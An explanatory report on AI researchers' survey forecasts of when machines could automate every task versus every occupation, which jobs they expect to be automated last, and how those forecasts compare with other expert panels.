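# Which occupations AI experts expect to be automated last, and why

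## The surveys and their two questions about full automation

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which AI researchers estimate when machines will be able to do various kinds of human work. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it with outside co-authors in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents estimate dates for single tasks, such as folding laundry, and single jobs, such as surgeon. The organizers also ask about full automation, using two different questions. Some respondents estimate the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others estimate the date of full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

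*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that the combined answers from 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116, although the two sound like nearly the same event. Taken literally, these dates imply a 69-year period in which machines could probably do every task better than any worker but probably couldn't yet do every occupation.

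Respondents may answer the two questions differently because they believe a few occupations are far harder to automate than the rest, and the organizers do ask them to name one. The difference might instead come from how the questions are worded, or from respondents thinking of a job as more than its tasks. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of who answered, what they read and how the organizers turned their replies into dates.

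### Who answered

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which was aimed at everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 authors contacted and offered a financial reward, 352 responded (21%). In 2022 the organizers wrote to a random half of the 2021 authors at the same conferences and received 738 responses (17%).

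The 2023 survey was much larger. The organizers added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and found email addresses for 20,066 authors. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 18,459 of the addresses worked and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The organizers had first tested payment on two pilot groups of about a thousand people each, offering $50 to one group and nothing to the other. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organizers offered $50 to everyone. Katja Grace, who leads the project, also ran a fourth survey in 2024, but as of October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed its results as forthcoming.

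With a 15% response rate, the sample could be skewed. To check for this, the organizers looked up public information on 369 people who had responded in 2023 and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Most such traits had no significant association with the dates people gave for HLMI, but region did. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others and were somewhat underrepresented.

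Region does not explain the gap between the two questions, though. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and FAOL in 104, while those educated in North America expected them in 74 and 169 years. The two groups disagreed sharply about timing, but both expected the last occupation to be automated many decades after the last task.

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gives each respondent a random selection of the questions. In 2023 this produced 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL, from different people. FAOL has fewer answers because fewer people were asked about it, not because many skipped it. On average, people answered 96% of the ordinary questions they saw, and 90% answered even the most-skipped one, on when the job of AI researcher would become automatable.

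Respondents were randomly assigned to answer about either tasks or occupations, so the gap between 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations is a difference between two groups, and no respondent contradicted themselves. Because assignment was random, the groups should hold much the same opinions on average, and most of the difference must come from the questions or what they brought to mind. The drawback is that nobody had to reconcile the two dates, so the data contain no direct record of how a researcher who believed in the gap would defend it.

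### What the two questions ask

The first group of respondents read that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second group first read that an occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines "can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". They then read that full automation of labor arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built that "carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people.

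Both groups also read two instructions that narrow the question. The first is to leave out anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member. A machine that weighed evidence better than any juror would therefore count, even if no court would let it serve. The second is "Think feasibility, not adoption," so a job counts as automatable if machines could do it better and more cheaply, even if every employer keeps hiring people for it.

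The wording of the FAOL question excludes deployment, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, mistakenly describes the estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The mistake is easy to make, and some respondents may have made it too.

Once adoption is set aside, the differences between the definitions do not easily explain the 69-year gap between the forecasts. Grace and colleagues point out that it is natural to think of an occupation as a complex task or a collection of tasks. Machines that can do every task can then do every occupation, or nearly every one. The FAOL definition itself refers to an occupation as "the task". The 2016 survey's organizers had intended the occupation question as another way of asking about HLMI, and they called the two "logically similar".

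Grace and colleagues adapted the HLMI definition from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who had asked about a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The 2016 version is stricter because it covers all tasks rather than most professions, requires machines to be better rather than as good, and adds the condition on cost.

The remaining difference in wording is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents estimating when FAOL would arrive could allow for wars or other disasters that might slow research.

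### What comes before the FAOL question

The HLMI group answers its question directly, while the FAOL group first answers a series of questions about particular jobs. The questionnaire, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), includes the full series.

After reading the definition of a fully automatable occupation, respondents give three estimates for each of four jobs, shown in a grid in this order: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher. In the final-occupation question, they then write in an existing occupation that they think will be among the last to become fully automatable. After a reminder to consider feasibility, not adoption, they estimate when that occupation will become fully automatable. They read the definition of full automation of labor only after answering these questions, and then estimate a date for it.

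By this point a respondent has spent some minutes on individual jobs and has just picked an especially difficult one. Grace and colleagues mention this sequence and the missing assumption about scientific activity as possible causes of the gap, but they do not claim to know the cause.

### Two ways of asking for a date

AI Impacts asks every timing question in one of two forms and randomly assigns each respondent to one form for the whole survey. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents give a number of years for each of three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, they give a probability for each of three periods, normally 10, 20 and 50 years. The HLMI question uses 40 years instead of 50 because of a slip in an earlier survey, which the organizers kept so that results would stay comparable.

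Suppose a researcher thinks full automation of labor has an even chance of arriving within 50 years, and is equally likely to arrive in any given year if it has not arrived already. In the fixed-probabilities framing, this researcher would answer that the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90% after 8, 50 and 166 years. In the fixed-years framing, the researcher would answer that the chance is 13% within 10 years, 24% within 20 and 50% within 50. Both sets of answers express the same belief, so the framing would not change a perfectly consistent person's forecast.

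Respondents gave different dates depending on the form of the question. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while the fixed-years group gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. The fixed-years form also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues noted after the first survey that research on forecasting gives no clear guidance on which form is more accurate, so the organizers combine the two.

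### From three numbers to one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The organizers discard answers that make no sense, such as those in which the probability of the event having happened falls over time. They then draw a smooth curve through each respondent's three points to get a probability for every year.

For this they use the cumulative gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and climb toward 100%. Two numbers determine the curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches along the time axis. The fitting program searches for the pair that gives the smallest sum of squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's at the three dots.

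The next step is to average the curves. For each future year, the organizers add up the probabilities on all the individual curves and divide by the number of respondents:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability, on respondent i's curve, that the event happens within t years. The average of these curves is the aggregate forecast, and its 50% date is the year it crosses 50%.

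Averaging the curves gives a different result from averaging the dates. For example, two respondents might each think the chance of arrival stays constant from year to year, but one gives a 50% chance of arrival by year 20 and the other by year 100. The average of those dates is year 60. But by year 41 the first curve has reached about 75% and the second about 25%, so the average curve crosses 50% nineteen years before the average date.

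For distant events, the forecast also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. A respondent in the fixed-years group who gives FAOL a 30% chance within 50 years has not said when the chance reaches 50%, so that date comes from the gamma curve. The FAOL date of 2116 was 93 years away at the time of the 2023 survey, so it depends on this extrapolation much more than the HLMI date does.

### The dates in all three surveys

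The aggregate forecasts for the two events are as follows, with the gap between them in years.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | FAOL, 10% | Gap | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 11 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 10 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues give the 2016 date for FAOL as 2138 in their table but as 2136 in their text. The more precise date is 2138, because the main text of the 2016 survey's own paper puts the 50% point 122 years ahead. Its abstract rounds this to 120 years, which would give 2136. AI Impacts' first announcement of the 2022 findings, *2022 ai expert survey results*, gives 2059 for HLMI, while the later paper gives 2060. AI Impacts acknowledges there that its headline date leaves out the answers about FAOL, which it calls "conceptually similar" and which gave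 much later dates in the 2016 survey.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is far smaller at the 10% point than at the 50% point (10 years against 69 in the 2023 survey), but the ratio between them hardly changes. Counting from 2023, HLMI reaches 10% after 4 years and FAOL after 14, which is 3.5 times as long. HLMI reaches 50% after 24 years and FAOL after 93, which is 3.9 times as long. The ratios for 2022 are also close to 4, and those for 2016 are between 2 and 3. The FAOL group's forecast therefore looks like the HLMI forecast stretched out in time, rather than the HLMI forecast with a fixed delay added for the last few jobs.

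The FAOL date is also less stable than the HLMI date. It moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier by 2023, while the HLMI date moved by one year and then by 13. Small samples probably explain part of this, since only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022. But the drop after 2022 is unlikely to be pure chance. Among respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing, Grace and colleagues estimated the drop at 38 years after trimming extreme answers, with a confidence interval from 13 to 62 years. The wider pool of respondents in 2023 doesn't explain the drop either, because authors from the original two conferences and authors from the added venues gave FAOL dates only about six years apart.

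The organizers also estimate when machines will match people by asking respondents how long they have worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. If each area kept progressing at the same rate, the median area in the 2023 survey would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This is weak evidence against the FAOL date, because half of the areas would take longer than the median and the areas together do not cover all human work.

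## Which occupations the respondents placed last

ESPAI asks respondents about four jobs by name. In all three surveys, they placed AI researcher last and surgeon second to last, and they expected machines to be able to do the work of truck drivers and retail salespeople decades sooner. The 2023 survey also asked respondents to name a job they expected to be automated late. They most often chose one in computing or mathematics, followed by one in science.

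### The four named jobs in 2016

The first survey, by Grace and colleagues, gives the fullest figures. Its aggregate forecast puts the 50% date at 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons. For the job of AI researcher, the 50% date was 80 years away (2096) among respondents who took their first degree in Europe, 109 years away among those who took it in Asia and 124 years away (2140) among those who took it in North America.

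Respondents from all three regions put surgeon third and AI researcher fourth. Those educated in Asia expected the first three jobs to become automatable sooner than the others did (surgeon after 31 years, for example, against 41 in North America and 46 in Europe). They did not give an earlier date for AI researcher, their own profession, and even placed it five years after FAOL. That can't be right, because FAOL covers that occupation too. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question that year, so a few inconsistent or missing answers could have caused the reversal.

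AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers before any curve fitting. The first three columns of figures below come from the fixed-probabilities group and the last three from the fixed-years group.

| Median answer, 2016 | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
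| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Respondent's own choice of a late job | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |

In the fixed-probabilities group, the 90% date is four or five times as far away as the 10% date for every job. Respondents' uncertainty was therefore roughly proportional to how far away they expected a job's automation to be. The gap between the 10% and 90% dates is 15 years for truck driver and 75 years for AI researcher.

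Both groups gave a 50% chance that truck drivers' work would be automated within 10 years, and their estimates for retail salespeople were also fairly close. For surgeons, one group gave a 50% chance within 30 years and the other within 50. They disagreed much more about AI researchers, where the first group gave a 50% chance within 50 years and the second gave 10%.

This disagreement leads to a very late date once curves are fitted to the answers. A gamma curve fitted to answers of 0%, 1% and 10% reaches 50% only after about 120 years. The aggregate forecast averages such curves with those of the fixed-probabilities group, which helps explain why the regional dates for AI researcher are so much later than 50 years.

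The fixed-years answers barely constrain the date of automation for the job that respondents chose themselves. The median answers were 0%, 0% and 3.5%. A gamma curve that reaches 50% after 95 years comes within half a percentage point of all three, and so does one that reaches 50% after 190 years.

### The same jobs in 2022 and 2023

For the two later surveys, Grace and colleagues plot the 50% dates of the four jobs, with ranges from 25% to 75%, but do not print the numbers. Readers can still narrow down the dates from the 2023 survey, because its chart lists jobs and tasks in order of date and an earlier version of the paper gives dates for several of the tasks.

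- Truck driver comes between two tasks that Grace and colleagues put at 12 years, so its date is about 2035.
- Retail salesperson comes just before those tasks. Its date is also later than in 2016, so it falls between 2031 and 2035.
- Surgeon comes after a task dated 27 years ahead and is also later than in 2016, which puts it after 2053.
- AI researcher comes between surgeon and FAOL, so its date is somewhere between 2053 and 2116. It is the only one of the four jobs with an earlier date than in 2016.

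Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2022 gave later automation dates for all four jobs than respondents in 2023 did. In both years, respondents placed the automation of truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons further off than respondents had in 2016.

Truck driver is the clearest example. In 2016, respondents expected machines to be able to do the job in 11 years. In 2023, a new group of respondents expected it to take 12. The 2016 group expected machines to be able to do a retail salesperson's job four years later than a truck driver's, while the 2023 group expected it slightly earlier.

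Surgeon and AI researcher stayed in third and fourth place, the last two in the order. In 2023, respondents expected both occupations to be automated after 2047, the year by which other respondents expected machines to be able to do every task.

### The jobs respondents chose themselves

The final-occupation question leaves respondents free to name any existing job. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues sorted the replies into the job families of O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They report the five most common:

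| O*NET job family | Replies in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

These families are broad, so two people whose replies fall in the same one may have had quite different jobs in mind. The first includes software developers, statisticians and mathematicians, and O*NET also puts computer science researchers there. The second includes physicists, economists and psychologists. Surgeons, nurses and dentists are all healthcare practitioners, and the last family includes both novelists and professional athletes.

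The replies show no consensus. The five families contain 312 replies in total, and 774 people gave a usable date for FAOL at the end of the same series of questions. If nearly all of those people also named a job, the five families cover about 40% of the replies and the largest covers about 12%.

Still, the most popular choices were mostly professional or creative jobs, and manual trades such as construction and repair did not make the top five. The two leading families cover much of the work that respondents do themselves or see their colleagues do. Respondents may have chosen these jobs because they know the difficulties from experience, or because they had just estimated when the job of AI researcher would be automated and still had it in mind, and the counts fit either explanation.

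Respondents also estimated when the job they had named would be automated. In 2016 the median answer in the fixed-probabilities group was 100 years, twice the 50 years for AI researcher. The typical respondent that year must therefore have had in mind a job they considered much harder to automate than AI research.

That median of 100 years is also very close to the median for full automation of labor (FAOL), which AI Impacts gives as 90 years and Grace and colleagues, summarizing the same survey, give as 100. A consistent respondent can't date FAOL before the job they have just named, so a median of 90 would mean that some respondents were inconsistent or skipped one of the questions. With either figure, respondents seem to have expected full automation at about the same time as the job they named. The FAOL date then depends heavily on which job comes to mind and how far off it seems.

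### How the answers moved between 2022 and 2023

Grace and colleagues tested whether the answers changed between the last two surveys, using only respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing. They compared trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers at both ends, so that a few answers in the thousands of years would not determine the result. The table shows how much sooner respondents to the 2023 survey expected a 50% chance than respondents to the 2022 survey did.

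| Question | Years sooner in 2023 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations (FAOL) | 38 | 13 to 62 |
| Respondent's own choice of a late job | 32 | 5 to 59 |
| AI researcher | 22 | 9 to 35 |
| All tasks (HLMI) | 12 | 8 to 17 |
| Surgeon | 6 | 0.3 to 12 |
| Retail salesperson | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Truck driver | 0 | −3 to 2 |

The three most distant dates moved the most. The nearer dates follow this pattern less closely, since the date for surgeon is later than the one for HLMI but moved less. There is good evidence that AI researcher moved more than truck driver or retail salesperson, because its interval does not overlap with theirs. The three largest changes cannot be reliably ranked because their intervals overlap almost completely.

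As with FAOL, the wider pool of respondents in 2023 does not explain the change in the dates predicted for the four jobs. For each job, authors from the original venues and authors from the added venues gave dates less than half a year apart.

Much of the pattern could arise if respondents had simply come to expect faster progress in general. In the aggregate forecasts, the wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 38 years to 24, and the wait for full automation of labor (FAOL) fell from 142 to 93. Both fell by a little over a third, which took 14 years off the first forecast and 49 off the second. The forecast for a distant job can therefore change by many years even if respondents have learned nothing new about that job.

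A general cut does not fit every answer, though. A third off a wait of ten or twelve years would be three or four years, and the interval for truck driver rules that out. Since respondents count from the day they take the survey, and about fourteen months separated the two surveys, an unchanged wait in fact puts truck driver about a year later on the calendar. (The earlier date that Grace and colleagues report for this job comes from the aggregate forecast, which also includes the fixed-years group.)

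Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a best-selling novel or story 6 years sooner than respondents in 2022 had. The estimate for proving publishable theorems did not change, although it was further off (the interval for the change runs from 7 years later to 7 years sooner). ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and it was far more clearly relevant to writing fiction than to driving trucks or, at that time, to research mathematics. Respondents were probably reacting partly to what they had seen AI do that year and partly to a sense that AI progress was speeding up in general.

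The size of the changes is a reason not to rely on any particular late date. No event in those fourteen months could have shown that machines would master AI research 22 years sooner, rather than 10 or 40. Respondents had little evidence for choosing a date so far ahead, and a similar group could easily give a very different one after another eventful year. The order of the jobs is better supported, because surgeon and AI researcher stayed at the end of the list while the dates changed.

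The 2024 survey could show whether the dates have kept getting earlier, but as of January 2026 the AI Impacts blog had still not posted the results. The latest ESPAI answers available for any occupation are therefore from 2023.

### The single tasks placed last

Other parts of the survey ask about tasks instead of jobs. In 2023 each respondent dated four tasks out of a list of 39, which gave about 250 estimates for each task. Respondents thought that 33 of the 39 had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Grace and colleagues list the other six:

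| Task | Years to a 50% chance | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-unsolved problem in mathematics | 27 | 2050 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 | 2045 |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write the paper | 19 | 2042 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 | 2040 |
| Replicate a published machine learning study | 12 | 2035 |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 12 | 2035 |

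The task descriptions are demanding. For the first task, an AI system gets a list of famous open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and has to solve one without further human input. For the second, it has to routinely produce publishable theorems that it thought of itself. For the third, it gets a one-sentence research question and has to produce a paper good enough for a leading machine learning conference. For the wiring task, it gets a one-sentence description and the information about the house that a human electrician would get.

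Five of the six tasks are research, which matches the two job families that respondents named most often. The sixth is wiring a house, which respondents thought would take longer to automate than any other physical task on the list, including folding laundry and outrunning the fastest humans in a 5-kilometer street race. Yet construction, the job family that includes electricians, was not among the five most common choices for occupations that would be automated late.

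Writing machine learning papers is central to an AI researcher's job, and all the respondents had published such papers. They expected AI to be able to write one by 2042, but they expected the job of AI researcher to become fully automatable later than that of surgeon, and so after 2053. The two questions set different standards, which could explain some of the difference. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. The paper only has to be good enough for a conference to accept, whatever it costs to produce. A job counts as fully automatable only when machines do it better and more cheaply than people.

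The question about the paper-writing task also gives more detail than the one about the job. It describes the task in a full sentence, with its starting point and the quality required. For the job, the questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022) shows only the words "AI researcher" in a grid, so respondents have to decide for themselves what the job includes. Some may count supervising students, raising money or choosing which questions are worth studying.

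The tasks that respondents consider hardest have changed since the first survey. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents expected three tasks to take much longer than the rest: proving publishable theorems (43 years), matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition for undergraduates (34 years), and writing a best-seller (33 years). They expected the next task, beating the best Go players after training on no more games than those players had played, to take 18 years.

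By 2023, respondents gave AI at least an even chance of managing each of the Putnam competition and the best-seller within ten years, which moved their dates from about 2050 to 2033 or sooner. The date for publishable theorems moved from 2059 to 2045. Grace and colleagues compared 18 of the 2016 tasks with the later surveys and found that 15 had moved later and only these three, which had been the furthest away, had moved earlier. The four jobs followed the same pattern, with only AI researcher moving earlier.

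## What other expert panels say about which jobs go last

Several other groups of experts have judged which jobs AI will affect soonest. For jobs that ESPAI also covers, they mostly agree with it that driving and shop work come early and medicine comes late. They disagree about computing. ESPAI's respondents most often named a job in computing or mathematics as one of the last to be automated, while forecasters in December 2026 expect software developers to lose a larger share of their jobs than any other occupation on their list.

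Some of this disagreement comes from differences in the questions. ESPAI asks about feasibility, while other organizers ask whether a job is "at risk" or how many people will hold it in some future year. The answers can differ because a job can lose workers long before machines can do all of it, or keep them long after.

### Sorting jobs by risk

The best-known exercise of this kind predates ESPAI. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was at risk of automation within two decades. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) describes how they reached that figure. At a workshop in Oxford, a small group of economists and machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations from the O*NET database by hand as at risk or not, choosing only those they felt confident about. The group judged 37 to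 be at risk. Frey and Osborne then trained a machine learning program on these labels and used it to classify 702 occupations.

Walsh's accuracy figures imply that the program reproduced the workshop's label for about 61 of the 70 occupations. The 47% estimate therefore depends heavily on what a few people thought about 70 jobs.

Frey and Osborne suggested three barriers to automation: complex perception or manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence. The two jobs that ESPAI's respondents put last fit this account, since surgery requires skilled hands and AI research requires new ideas. So do the job families they most often named as late, such as science, healthcare, management and the arts. Retail sales fits less well, because salespeople deal with people all day, yet the respondents expected machines to be able to do the job within about a decade. The barriers are also broad enough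 to cover nearly any profession, so the fit is only weak support for ESPAI's order.

Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wanted to know whether larger groups would agree with the workshop. In January and February 2017, three groups sorted the same 70 occupations: 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and readers of an article about AI and poker on The Conversation, a news site where academics write for the public. All three groups also estimated when computers would match a typical person in most professions.

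| Group | People | Average number of occupations at risk, out of 70 | Median year for a 50% chance of machines doing most professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 2065 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 2061 |
| Non-experts | 473 | 36.5 | 2039 |

Both groups of experts were more cautious than the workshop, while the non-experts' median of 37 matched the workshop's figure. The small difference between AI and robotics experts could easily be due to chance. Across the whole sample, people who gave later dates for machines doing most professions also tended to put fewer occupations at risk. Respondents may have based both answers on a general sense of how fast AI was moving.

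The questionnaire's layout may have affected the counts. Each of the seven pages of occupations listed ten jobs, five from the riskier end of Frey and Osborne's ranking and five from the safer end. Respondents who noticed this might have leaned toward calling half the jobs at risk, and all three averages are fairly close to half.

Walsh reports how many occupations each group put at risk, but gives no results for individual occupations. The survey therefore shows that experts in 2017 expected a large share of jobs to remain unautomated for at least twenty years, but not which ones they expected to last longest. The experts' dates for a 90% chance, 2109 and 2118, are also of little help, because the only answers available beyond 2100 were "after 2100" and "never".

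In 2016, ESPAI's respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. Walsh's AI experts gave the same 50% date for machines that match a typical person in most professions, which is a far easier milestone. The two samples differ, but the shared date suggests that experts' dates depend only loosely on how demanding the milestone is.

### When machines could do all desk work

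A more recent panel has forecast when something close to full automation will happen, but only for mainly non-physical work. Each month, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions). At least 264 experts and superforecasters took part in the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

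The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and when this would happen if it does.

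The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree by 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Including the 20% chance that the panel won't agree by 2100 lowers the experts' probability from 50% to 40% for 2050 and from 75% to 60% for 2065, so the even chance falls in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two separate questions.

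The late 2050s is still more than half a century before 2116, ESPAI's date for full automation of labor (FAOL). LEAP's definition also refers to "every" occupation of a certain kind, so asking about occupations doesn't always produce dates after 2100. But LEAP's milestone is easier to reach because it leaves out physical work, allows machines to cost more than people, and requires machines to be able to do only 90% of the tasks in each job.

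Excluding physical work may matter less than it seems to, because construction and repair were not among the five jobs ESPAI's respondents most often said would be automated late. The remaining tenth of tasks could matter more if it contains the hardest work.

LEAP's panelists also considered robots in 2025, as part of a broader first-wave question that described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes, though not as fast as most people, and no car can drive itself everywhere. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses very similar scenarios. In its moderate scenario, robots do the dishes as quickly as people and robotaxis drive anywhere a person can. In its rapid scenario, robots can assist in any home or factory in the world.

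Each scenario also describes progress in research, software and creative work. An expert who expects fast progress in software but slow progress in robotics has to choose the scenario that is closest overall. The answers therefore can't show whether the panel expects manual jobs to be automated last.

The same question led to a dispute about what the answers meant. The Institute had asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The Institute reported these figures as the probabilities that experts gave the scenarios. Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel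 will choose the slow scenario would answer 30%, and so would one who is 99% sure.

Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that asking about the panel's later judgment made it possible to give forecasters an incentive to be accurate. Murphy still thought the results could serve as probabilities, as long as they were understood to be about the "best matching" scenario. By December 2, 2025, the Institute had changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

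Bouchard was right about the difference. An expert could be certain that the panel will split 30 to 70, and then neither number would measure the expert's uncertainty. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem because panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree. Their answers are still forecasts of opinion, though, and the panel might recognize AGI some years late or announce it too early.

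### How people at an AI company see their own work

In 2023, ESPAI's respondents expected their own profession, AI researcher, to be the last of the four named jobs to be automated. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), more than half of employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of the work they do now. Only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own jobs.

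Park's Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that in August 2026 Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all departments and the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults online. On average, the employees thought that by 2030 AI could do the work that takes up 75% of their working hours, while US adults with jobs put the figure at 28%.

Like ESPAI, this survey asked what AI could do, but it asked about a share of each person's current work. Someone who expects AI to do 80% of a researcher's work in 2030 may also think the remaining 20% will need a person for decades. The figures also don't separate AI researchers from Anthropic's lawyers, accountants or recruiters.

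Sacher and colleagues also asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, whether or not anyone used it for them. The hardest was a Nobel-level scientific discovery, which 91% of employees and 39% of the public thought AI could make by 2030. When Morning Consult repeated the question in September with 7,613 adults, 44% agreed. Science was the second most common choice when ESPAI's respondents named jobs that would be automated late. The employees' answer suggests they expect research to be automated much sooner, although a single discovery is much less than a scientist's whole job.

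Anthropic's employees helped build the product they are judging, so they may be too optimistic, but they may also know more about what it can do. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the employees said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. Sacher and colleagues attribute the difference in expectations to this kind of experience. Both groups linked AI doing more of their own work to higher unemployment in much the same way.

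In Walsh's survey, by contrast, the experts expected slower progress than the public. Expert opinion may have changed since 2017, but the surveys also reached different people. Walsh's experts were mostly conference authors, and the non-experts had just read an article about a victory for AI.

### Which jobs will employ fewer people

The remaining panels forecast employment, which can stay high even when machines are very capable. Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about both employment and AI capabilities. Some groups were small, with 27 AI company employees, 24 policy researchers and 38 superforecasters.

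In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the experts forecast that 55% of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% at the time of the survey. They attributed about half of the fall, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI. A forecast that an occupation will still employ many people is therefore poor evidence that machines won't be able to do the work.

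Karger and colleagues also found that experts' long-run economic forecasts differed mainly because they held different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they expected different rates of AI progress. Two experts could therefore expect the same AI capabilities and still give very different forecasts for a job.

In 2024 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, asked AI experts and the public whether AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* compares their answers. Shibu (2025), in *These 3 Professions Are Most Likely to Vanish*, puts the number of experts at more than 1,000. According to NBC Miami, these were the jobs that the experts most often expected to shrink:

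| Occupation | Experts expecting fewer jobs within 20 years |
|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% |
| Truck drivers | 62% |
| Journalists | 60% |
| Factory workers | 60% |
| Software engineers | 50% |

In the Pew report by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, fewer than half of the experts expected job losses among musicians, teachers or medical doctors. The order broadly matches ESPAI's if cashiers are compared with retail salespeople and doctors with surgeons.

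The percentages show what share of experts expect a decline, but not how soon or how large. Cashiers would score 100% if every expert expected one in twenty to lose their job, while a job that half the experts expected to disappear would score only 50%.

Experts and the public disagreed most clearly about truck drivers, for whom only 33% of the public expected fewer jobs. Jeff Gottfried, an associate director of research at Pew, said the experts had improvements in driverless vehicles in mind. For this job at least, the experts seem to have based their employment forecast on what machines would be able to do. Experts were less worried than the public about employment as a whole, with 39% expecting fewer jobs, compared with 64% of the public.

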